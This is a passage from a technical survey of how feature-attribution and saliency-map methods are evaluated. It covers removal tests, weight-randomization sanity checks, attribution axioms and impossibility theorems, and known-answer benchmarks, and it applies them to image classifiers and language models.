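$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the rationale weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency is good because it means that the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction. With the top two patches as the rationale, Map B scores 0.9 on comprehensiveness and 0.1 on sufficiency, while Map A scores 0.3 and 0.7.

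The two measures give different scores in the film review. "Superb" alone is enough for a positive prediction, so its sufficiency is perfect, but its comprehensiveness is zero because the prediction doesn't change when it is deleted and "moving" remains. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026), ERASER kept these tests separate from agreement with human-highlighted words, which counted as plausibility.

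### From one label to generated text

A language model that writes an answer has no single class score to track, so the simplest substitute is the probability it gives its original answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, replace the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and record this probability after each step. A lower area under the curve is better, as in image deletion.

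The paper uses the test to evaluate CAGE, a method that counts indirect as well as direct influence. A prompt sentence has indirect influence when it affects an early step of the model's reasoning and that step affects the answer. The usual approach adds up only direct influences. CAGE beat it in all 80 of the paper's main comparisons, which cover four models, three datasets, five underlying attribution methods and two versions of the test. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, but the average improvement was 16% on arithmetic word problems and 11% on the other two datasets. This is fairly good evidence that indirect influence matters.

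One of the five underlying methods scores a sentence by overwriting it with end-of-sequence tokens and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. The evaluation does much the same to the prompt, which gives that method an advantage. RISE has a similar advantage in image deletion because it also builds its maps by masking. If "mattering" means having an effect when removed, a method that measures this effect should win, but the win then largely confirms that the method and the test share a definition.

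The advantage doesn't guarantee a better score. On the word problems with the smallest Llama model and without CAGE, the overwriting method scored 0.289 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.257, where lower is better. Presumably the effects of removing sentences one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together when the answer depends on several of them.

Shilpika and colleagues define removal differently, for single tokens. Their method averages over every token that could have stood in the same position, weighted by how probable the model finds each one given the rest of the prompt. The score of token $\mu$ in prompt $p$ for response $r$ is

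$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

A high score means that this particular token made the response much more likely. The method makes maps rather than grading them, and it was tried on only seven prompts, but it shows that a word can be "removed" without leaving a gap in the input.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions of the ERASER tests in 2024. Instead of deleting the top words outright, their tests keep or blank each word at random, with probabilities set by the map. The tests then measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original ones. Write $\Delta_0$ for this distance when every word is blank. For sufficiency, the test keeps word $i$ with a probability equal to its score $s_i$, which gives a distance $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$. For comprehensiveness, it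 blanks the word with that probability, which gives $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$. The scores are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

and for both of them higher is better.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) reports a flaw in this design. A map with larger scores keeps more words in the sufficiency test and blanks more in the other test, so it can do better on both even if it is no better at identifying which words matter. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores got the better Soft-NS, 0.132 compared with 0.089.

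Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the scores average to a fixed target $\pi$. For example, a map that scores four words 0.81, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01 keeps 0.9 words on average. Taking square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which keeps 1.4 of the four words on average, so $\pi = 0.35$. Any other map of these four words tested at $\pi = 0.35$ also keeps 1.4 on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

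The correction works for sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, random scores now come last on both main models, a Llama and a Mistral of 7 to 8 billion parameters, though no single method is consistently best.

The comprehensiveness results are much harder to interpret. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, has the highest average on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520. But random scores average 0.779 and 0.499, higher than several established methods on both models. On one model, they score higher than every other method on SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

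The larger of Grad-ELLM's two leads also comes from one dataset, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where its Soft-NC score reached 2.4 (Soft-NC can exceed 1). Across the other four datasets, raw attention and value zeroing, which blanks one token at a time inside the model, have higher average Soft-NC scores than Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan also chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses based on its results on these same metrics, separately for each dataset and model. Tuned settings caused the same problem in the pointing game.

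In these experiments, attribution methods mostly beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above 0.5. Perhaps the model needs much of the text as context before any one word can help it, or perhaps the maps rank the top words in the wrong order. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### When the model answers from memory

A prompt asks for a short biography of Einstein and lists some facts, including that he was born in Ulm. A researcher deletes that fact and runs the model again. The new biography still gives Ulm as his birthplace, because the model learned it in training. A removal test would therefore score the fact as unimportant, even if the model used it in the first run.

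Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, ran into this difficulty. They adapted the ERASER tests to generated text by letting the model write a new answer and checking how much of a chosen sentence $y$ from the original answer survives. If $x_S$ is the set of prompt sentences a method selects and $R$ measures retention, then

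$$\text{gap} = R(\text{answer to } x_S \text{ alone},\ y) - R(\text{answer to the prompt without } x_S,\ y)$$

A positive gap means the selected sentences preserve $y$ better than the rest of the prompt does. The main measure of retention is whether a second model classifies the new text as entailing $y$.

On biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, random selections had a gap of −0.24, compared with 0.11 for the paper's method, ESCI, and 0.13 for a version of LIME. The gaps for ESCI and LIME are small largely because retention stayed at about 0.5 after removal, even though the prompts told the model to use only the facts listed. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this high retention to the model's memory, but part of it may come from the measure. The entailment score ignores the "neutral" verdict and compares only entailment with contradiction, so a text that doesn't mention the birthplace can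 still score around one half.

Another of their measures deals with memory more directly. It rescales the likelihood the model gives the original sentence, so that 0 is the likelihood with an empty prompt and 1 is the likelihood with the full prompt. Anything the model can supply without a prompt therefore earns no credit. Under this measure, the gap for a simple baseline that selects prompt facts by their word overlap with the answer rises from 0.06 to 0.73, and the baseline goes from trailing LIME to beating it easily.

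Rezaee and colleagues still treat entailment as the gold standard, because methods that compute likelihoods themselves have an advantage when scored by likelihood. Word overlap has no such advantage, since it doesn't use the model. They explain its high score by noting that the facts it selects contain the answer's exact words, which makes those words more likely. This is a real effect of the prompt on the output, but it may reflect wording more than where the model got the fact.

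Neither measure can show whether the model's answer, "Ulm", came from the prompt or from its training data when the prompt was present, since the answer would be the same either way. Prompts about invented people would avoid this problem, because the model couldn't have learned their birthplaces in training.

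## Checking that a map depends on the model

A removal test ranks maps against each other, so one comes out best even if none describes the model. Some researchers therefore set minimum conditions that a method must meet before its other scores count. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of diagnoses from CT scans. If a researcher reassigns the diagnoses at random, trains a new classifier on them, and gets the same heatmaps as before, the heatmaps can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses, however well they score in a pointing game.

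### Scrambling the weights and the labels

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map of the network should change when the weights do. In the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for example, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, and new weights immediately give a new map. Adebayo and colleagues check for this dependence in three ways:

- In cascading randomization, they replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this takes 17 steps.
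- In independent randomization, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others as trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.
- In label randomization, they shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of them. The network can only do this by memorizing, and on new images it does no better than guessing.

They then compare the original and randomized networks' maps of the same image. They compute the Spearman rank correlation between the maps, both with signed scores and with absolute values. They also compute the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures patch by patch, and correlate the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarize the edges in each map.

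### Which methods passed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This method is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed under either kind of weight randomization, and the same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies them by Grad-CAM's map. After label randomization, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for sensible explanations.

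The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. In a map of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is zero on a black background, so a white digit stands out in the map even if the gradient is random.

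Adebayo and colleagues didn't say whether Integrated Gradients passed. In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) note that the original check has no threshold for when two maps count as similar. They propose counting a map as changed if the SSIM is below 0.99, a threshold based on a study in which people rated how alike two images looked. This threshold is very lenient, so a pass rules out little more than a map that ignores the weights altogether.

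Whether a method passes also depends on the similarity measure. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

### Tasks that hide the difference

A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so an untrained network may respond to it, and a trained network should too. The correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, and their similarity would not be evidence for or against the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where photographs often show one centred object. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both the trained model and the images on which researchers compare the maps.

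They therefore designed tasks on which trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, they combined two photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient behaved the same way, so both methods passed.

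These results contradict the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, although the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye. They don't show that the method depends on the model for ordinary photographs. There, the gradient's map changed and the guided map didn't, even though the network and pictures were the same, so the task alone can't explain the difference. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude more broadly that a condition both methods meet on a suitable task may be too weak to distinguish existing methods.

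### Why noise passes

The gradient may owe part of its success to noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one of the factors in SSIM:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between maps $A$ and $B$ within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is very low. A program that outputs random pixels would therefore score almost perfectly on a check meant to expose maps that ignore the model. Gradients in deep networks statistically resemble noise, which helps gradient maps pass the check.

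Binder and colleagues also object to randomizing from the top down, because it leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process. Partway through, the network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it. A correct map gives the lake a score of zero before and after randomization, so the two maps should partly agree.

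Large activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a layer with random weights adds up two groups with the same number of activations, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. A theorem in the paper shows that if the large group's weighted total is positive, the small group has about a 3% chance of outweighing it. The same regions of the picture will therefore usually dominate the map whatever the random weights are.

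Some networks' outputs barely change when a layer's weights are randomized. In a ResNet, for example, skip connections carry a layer's input past its weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. A faithful map should then stay largely the same, but it would score worse on the check for doing so.

They compared the randomization check with a removal test, which replaced the highest-scored regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the removal test, but worse on the randomization check. Five of the six researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, and they concede that removal tests are imperfect, so this result alone wouldn't discredit the check.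 But their arguments about noise and intact layers don't depend on it. They conclude that researchers should use the check only to test whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström and colleagues replied in 2024 with two revised tests. Their smooth version averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that random variation largely cancels out. Their efficient version randomizes the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, which requires no similarity measure. They reason that a network that has learned nothing should produce a more disordered map. Pure noise should fail this test because it is already about as disordered as a map can be. Randomizing every layer also leaves no trained lower layers. Neither revision resolves Yona and Greenfeld's objection, because an untrained network may still respond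 to the only object in the picture.

### What a pass shows

Researchers still use the original checks. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled weights from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. It concluded from the low correlations that its maps depend strongly on the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied cascading randomization to a new image transformer and drew a stronger conclusion. It took the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions really are what the model sees.

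A method can pass this check and still give wrong scores. For example, a method could compute the correct contributions for the six-patch model and then assign each one to the next patch. Its map would be $(0, 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.7)$, with five of the six scores wrong, but it would pass because every change in the contributions would change the map. A method that produces Map A by highlighting objects regardless of the model would fail. A clear failure is therefore more informative than a pass, provided that the randomization changed how the network behaves.

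### Axioms in formulas

Axioms set minimum conditions by proof, with no need for an experiment. Write $a_i(f, x)$ for the score of feature $i$ when a method explains $f(x)$ relative to the baseline $x'$. Four axioms recur in the literature:

- Completeness: $\sum_i a_i(f, x) = f(x) - f(x')$.
- Sensitivity: if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $a_i(f, x) \neq 0$.
- Implementation invariance: if $f(z) = g(z)$ for every input $z$, then $a_i(f, x) = a_i(g, x)$, even if the two networks have different weights.
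- Linearity: $a_i(f + \lambda g, x) = a_i(f, x) + \lambda\, a_i(g, x)$ for any number $\lambda$.

Under implementation invariance, networks that compute the same function should get the same map. An unchanged map should therefore count as a failure in a randomization check only if the new weights change the network's function.

Tomsett and colleagues' example of a map with the same score for every pixel shows how little these axioms can exclude. Such a map might divide the total equally among the $n$ features:

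$$a_i(f, x) = \frac{f(x) - f(x')}{n}$$

The scores add up to the right total, so the map is complete. If changing a single feature changed the output, that feature gets a non-zero score, and so does every other feature. The formula satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the model's outputs. It is also linear in $f$. In the six-patch model, every patch would score $1/6$, so the heatmap would be a single colour.

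Researchers usually pair sensitivity with a second condition, that $a_i(f, x) = 0$ if $f$ never depends on feature $i$. Some papers call this condition sensitivity too. It excludes the flat map, because patches 3, 4 and 6 don't affect the six-patch model.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the companion condition and completeness together determine the map of any model that uses only one feature, because that feature must receive the whole difference. Linearity extends this result to sums of such models, so the axioms allow only Map B in the six-patch example.

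For smooth models in general, they prove that any method satisfying these axioms gives the gradient multiplied by $x - x'$, plus a remainder. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the size of the remainder is at most

$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ measures the model's maximum curvature, and $L$ limits how fast the map can change as the model changes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the axioms too restrictive, because a method that obeys them may inherit the faults of gradient times input, including its tendency to trace edges.

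This is a serious concern for nearly linear models, where the remainder is small. It's much less clear that it is one for image networks. A photograph has tens of thousands of features or more, which makes the bound loose. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, also have kinks, and the curvature of a smooth approximation grows without limit as it gets closer to a kink. Methods that satisfy all the axioms can also still disagree. For example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give different maps for $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

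### What a reader can infer from a complete map

People who read a heatmap usually want to know how changing the input would change the model's output, such as whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

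A model with one feature shows why. Suppose its output is 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 1 at the input, where the feature is 1. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be 1. The output might rise steadily between the two points, so that increasing the feature a little beyond 1 raises it further. Or it might climb to 1.5 at the halfway point and then fall, so that increasing the feature lowers it. The score is 1 in both cases, so the map can't be used to tell the two models apart.

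The theorem generalizes this construction by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Completeness makes the score depend on a baseline that may be far away, so changing the model far from the input can produce any score without affecting its behaviour nearby.

Now suppose the reader has to choose between two possible behaviours using only the map. Let $p_0$ be the lowest probability of a correct verdict over all models with the first behaviour, and $p_1$ the same for the second. Then

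$$p_0 + p_1 \leq 1$$

and tossing a coin already achieves $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12$. The proof requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of possible models to include simple piecewise linear functions. Moderately large ReLU networks meet the second requirement.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a reader can learn from its attributions. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, which is a different claim. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does make a claim of that kind. It states that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. The proof starts from the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that rely on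 different features. A ranking that is faithful to each of these models has to change from one to the next.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. For the simple models $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the paper shows that the sign of the score differs from that of the local slope between a quarter and half of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether the maps could be used to tell which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much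 better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

The tabular results are more convincing than the image results. In the image experiments, the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested only ten pixels per image. A map could fail to predict the effect of a single pixel and still correctly show that a whole watermark matters.

### What escapes the theorem

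Most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The gradient also works for nonlinear models when the change to the input is small enough, because it measures the local slope and doesn't use a distant baseline. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail even for such small changes.

A reader who can state the question precisely may not need a map. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a test that runs the model $n$ times with random values of one feature and looks for a change in the output. It assumes that the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the input. If the feature really has no effect, the test never raises a false alarm. If the feature can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, the test detects this with probability

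$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a probability of about 92%. When ten pixels are varied together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. This test is reliable because there is a limit on how fast the output can change, but that limit doesn't make complete and linear maps reliable.

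Taimeskhanov and Garreau read the impossibility result as a consequence of assumptions that are too general. They keep only linearity and build their maps from simple models whose explanation they consider clear, namely functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of such functions, so its map is the corresponding sum of maps. With two features between 0 and 1, their simplest choice leads to

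$$a_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad a_2 = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\,dy$$

Each score is the model's average output when one feature keeps its value and the other varies. Other starting choices reproduce existing attribution methods. The paper also derives exact formulas for deep ReLU networks and begins to work out which map is best under a given evaluation metric.

If we extend this rule to the six-patch model and let each $z_i$ vary between 0 and 1, it gives patch 5 a score of 0.85, patch 2 a score of 0.6 and patch 1 a score of 0.55. The ranking is correct, but the three unused patches each get 0.5, because the scores include the model's average output. The score for $x_1$ also uses only outputs at the current value of $x_1$, so it can't show what would happen if $x_1$ changed.

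The 2025 framework usefully makes the choice of definition explicit, but it doesn't restore the missing guarantee. The impossibility theorem covers ReLU networks, and an exact formula for a map doesn't establish what a reader can infer from it. Restricting the models to linear ones does restore a guarantee, as does asking a precise question and running the model enough times to answer it.

### Stability under small changes

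Another proposed minimum condition is that similar inputs should get similar maps. If an invisible change to a photograph moves the highlighted region from the dog to the sofa, a user has reason to distrust the heatmap. A common metric takes the largest difference between the map of $x$ and the maps of nearby training inputs:

$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in N(x)} \lVert a(x) - a(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2$$

where $N(x)$ contains the training inputs within a fixed distance of $x$ that the model puts in the same class. Lower is better. Other researchers search deliberately for a small change that keeps the predicted class but alters the map as much as possible. They may then compare the rank correlation of the two maps or the overlap between their top-scored features.

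*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests count the model's own instability against the attribution method. Two pictures that look the same to a person may be very different to the network. In one example, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of 0.06 raised the share to 85%. If the network's response changes that much, a faithful map may have to change as well.

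They propose a metric called output similarity-based robustness, which is the average distance between maps for inputs that are close together and also get nearly the same score for the predicted class. To find such inputs, they train a separate image generator for each picture. In their experiments, however, they allow a large difference in the class score, limited mainly by the requirement that the predicted class stay the same. The older metric already has that requirement, so the two metrics may differ less in practice than the definition suggests.

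Equal outputs don't guarantee equal reasons either. The model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 for both $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$, but a small decrease in $x_1$ lowers the output only for the first input, and a small decrease in $x_2$ only for the second. The new metric penalizes the gradient map for correctly switching from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, but gives a perfect stability score to the flat map, which assigns 0.5 to both features for both inputs.

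## Scoring a map against an answer known by construction

In the six-patch example, we know map B is correct because we can read the model's formula. Known-answer tests aim for the same certainty with real networks by controlling the data, the architecture or the weights. Many of these tests reuse the overlap formulas but replace the human annotation with a region fixed by the experiment.

### Pictures made to order

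Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, generate scenes of three to ten coloured solids on a plain grey surface and ask a network questions about them. If the question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is the sphere's silhouette, which the scene generator supplies exactly. The background is the same in every picture, so it can't help the network answer. A question about another object in the same scene has a different correct region, so a method that highlights whatever is prominent, regardless of the question, scores badly.

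The benchmark uses the energy score, under the name relevance mass accuracy, and a second score called rank accuracy. If the silhouette has $K$ pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scored pixels that lie inside it. Arras and colleagues designed both scores so that a map needn't match the object's outline, but a rank accuracy of 1 requires the $K$ highest-scored pixels to fill the silhouette. A network might recognize metal from one bright reflection, and a correct map of that network would have a rank accuracy below 1.

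The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones, for which it is less certain what a map should highlight. To count the objects left of a grey cube, a network needs the cube and the objects on its left, and perhaps also has to rule out the ones on its right. Arras and colleagues provide four alternative masks for the complex questions. They report each method with the settings that scored best on the benchmark, but a user without masks to score against can't tune a method that way.

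Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, establish only that a feature matters more to one network than to another, not how important it is. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 pictures, each with an object, such as a dog, pasted into a scene, such as a bamboo forest. All ten kinds of object appear equally often in all ten kinds of scene. Yang and Kim train one network to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes in the same pictures.

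To check that this worked, Yang and Kim replaced the scenes with grey. The scene network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 9.8%, about chance, but the object network's accuracy held up. Removing the objects had the opposite effect. A good method should therefore score the dog higher in the object network's map than in the scene network's. Two further metrics use a single network. In the first, a pasted dog should score lower in the scene network's map than the scenery it covers. In the second, the researchers add a dog-like patch optimized to leave the output almost unchanged, and the map should hardly change either.

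Grad-CAM did well on all three metrics. The gradient did well on the two single-network metrics, but its maps differed little between the networks. Most of the other methods failed the patch test badly. In over 80% of the pictures, they gave the region a much higher score with the patch than without it.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered birds of 50 invented species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can redraw a bird without its beak and leave everything else intact. Some training pictures also have missing parts, so such a bird is not an out-of-distribution input. The drop in the network's score when a part is removed estimates that part's importance, and the map's scores for the five parts should correlate with these drops.

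This is a removal test with cleaner removals, but it still removes one part at a time, so it has the usual trouble with redundant features. A second metric accounts for redundancy. Hesse and colleagues know which sets of parts are enough to identify each species, and an accurate network has to use at least one of these sets. They find the set that best matches the parts highlighted in the map and measure how much of it the map covers. A map that highlights the whole bird would get a perfect score, so another metric penalizes highlighting irrelevant parts.

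### Forcing a network to use a feature

A network may not use a feature planted in its training data, even when that feature predicts the label. A 2020 benchmark led by Julius Adebayo paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that always matched the label, and treated the background as the correct answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on those pictures could classify them accurately from the background alone, the animal alone, or both. High accuracy therefore didn't prove that the network had used the background.

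Their own procedure makes the original picture useless:

1. Keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. With two classes, a network that uses only the original features can then expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% for $r = 0.5$.
2. Alter a region of every picture whose new label is positive, for instance by adding a watermark, and leave the negative pictures alone.
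3. Train a network. If its accuracy is well above the limit, it must be using the alteration.
4. Measure the share of the map's absolute scores that falls in the altered region. In a negative picture, use the region where the alteration would have been, since the network can rely on its absence.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$ to distinguish similar bird species. The alterations were blur, noise, watermarks and changes of brightness or hue. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. The chance of reaching 95% by guessing on 200 test pictures is far below one in a billion.

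None of the five attribution methods reliably put most of its score in the correct regions. SHAP did best, with 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. A map for a picture without the watermark could therefore mislead a reader, because the true reason for the prediction is an empty corner.

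They ran a similar test on attention weights, which some researchers read as a saliency map for text. They randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

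*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) leaves most of the training data unchanged and adds 20% more examples that contain made-up words. In the simplest version, one such word determines the label. In the others, the label depends on two such words, either because one counts only when the other is present or because their order matters.

They check the guarantee on new texts where only the inserted words predict the label. A network trained on the mixed data should be almost perfect on these texts, and it scored at least 99.7%. One trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, as expected. The metric is the precision of the one or two highest-ranked words. The table gives its range over three datasets for BERT, a transformer, and for an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word.

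| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (vector length) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient is the best choice for BERT and the worst for the LSTM when two words matter. Its precision of about one half there probably means that it usually finds one of the two words and misses the other. A network represents each word as a vector, so the gradient for a word is also a vector, and precision depends on how researchers reduce it to a single score. Using the average of its components instead of its length lowers the precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once,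 but differences this large are unlikely to come from chance alone.

### Controlling the architecture

In the grid pointing game, the researcher tiles photographs of different classes into one picture and computes the map for one of the classes. The score is the share of the map's positive total that falls in the photograph of that class, so a random map of a two-by-two grid scores about 1/4. The test assumes that the network's evidence for "elephant" comes from the elephant photograph, but a neighbouring photograph might also contribute. Hesse and colleagues add that such grids can be out-of-distribution.

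DiFull removes the first doubt by changing the network. It processes the cells separately and connects each class score to only one cell. The other cells can't affect that score, so any nonzero attribution to them is wrong under almost any definition of contribution. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are all zero for those cells.

Grad-CAM has no such protection, because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole picture. If the feature grids of the cells sit side by side in the same channels, Grad-CAM will highlight a pattern that supports the class in one cell even where it appears in the others and can't change the output. DiFull is good at exposing errors of this kind, but it doesn't show which pixels matter within the connected cell, so a method can get a perfect score and still highlight the wrong pixels there.

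### Building the network by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, go further and choose the weights of their small networks. Each network performs one kind of computation, such as taking a weighted sum, computing a logical AND, or using one feature to cancel another's effect. They call these unit tests, after the checks programmers run on separate pieces of code.

Nearly every method had an error of zero on the weighted sum, but cancellation was harder. For example, a normal temperature may lower a patient's predicted risk, but the reading means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the hand-built network, such a conflict pushes the gradient to zero, so gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero. These methods had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that samples Shapley values and 0.470 for KernelSHAP, which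 estimates them with a linear model.

One of the tests uncovered a software fault that nobody could have confirmed with an ordinary network. The test includes features that add the same amount to every class's score and therefore don't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a baseline, should give these features no credit. The version in Captum, a popular library, had an error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues explained the class scores instead of the probabilities and applied a normalization step recommended in the original DeepLIFT paper.

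They also trained a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. Removing one word at a time assigned the entire score to the trigger word. Shapley sampling assigned it 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%.

Even when every weight is known, the correct scores depend on how attribution is defined. Lee and colleagues derive their scores by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually 0. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, replacing either feature alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so this rule would give $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value each give a different map. A benchmark that adopts one of these definitions will count the other maps as errors. The results are most convincing where all reasonable definitions agree, as they do for the weighted sum and for features that have no effect.

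### Features that are useful but uninformative

Most tests with controlled data rely on the idea that an accurate network uses the features that carry information about the label. It may use others as well. Suppose $y$ is the quantity to predict, $n$ is noise unrelated to $y$, and the two inputs are

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $y$ exactly. If $y$ and $n$ have equal variance, a linear model that uses only $x_1$ can explain just half of the variance in $y$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor because it contains no information about $y$ on its own but improves the prediction by removing the noise from $x_1$.

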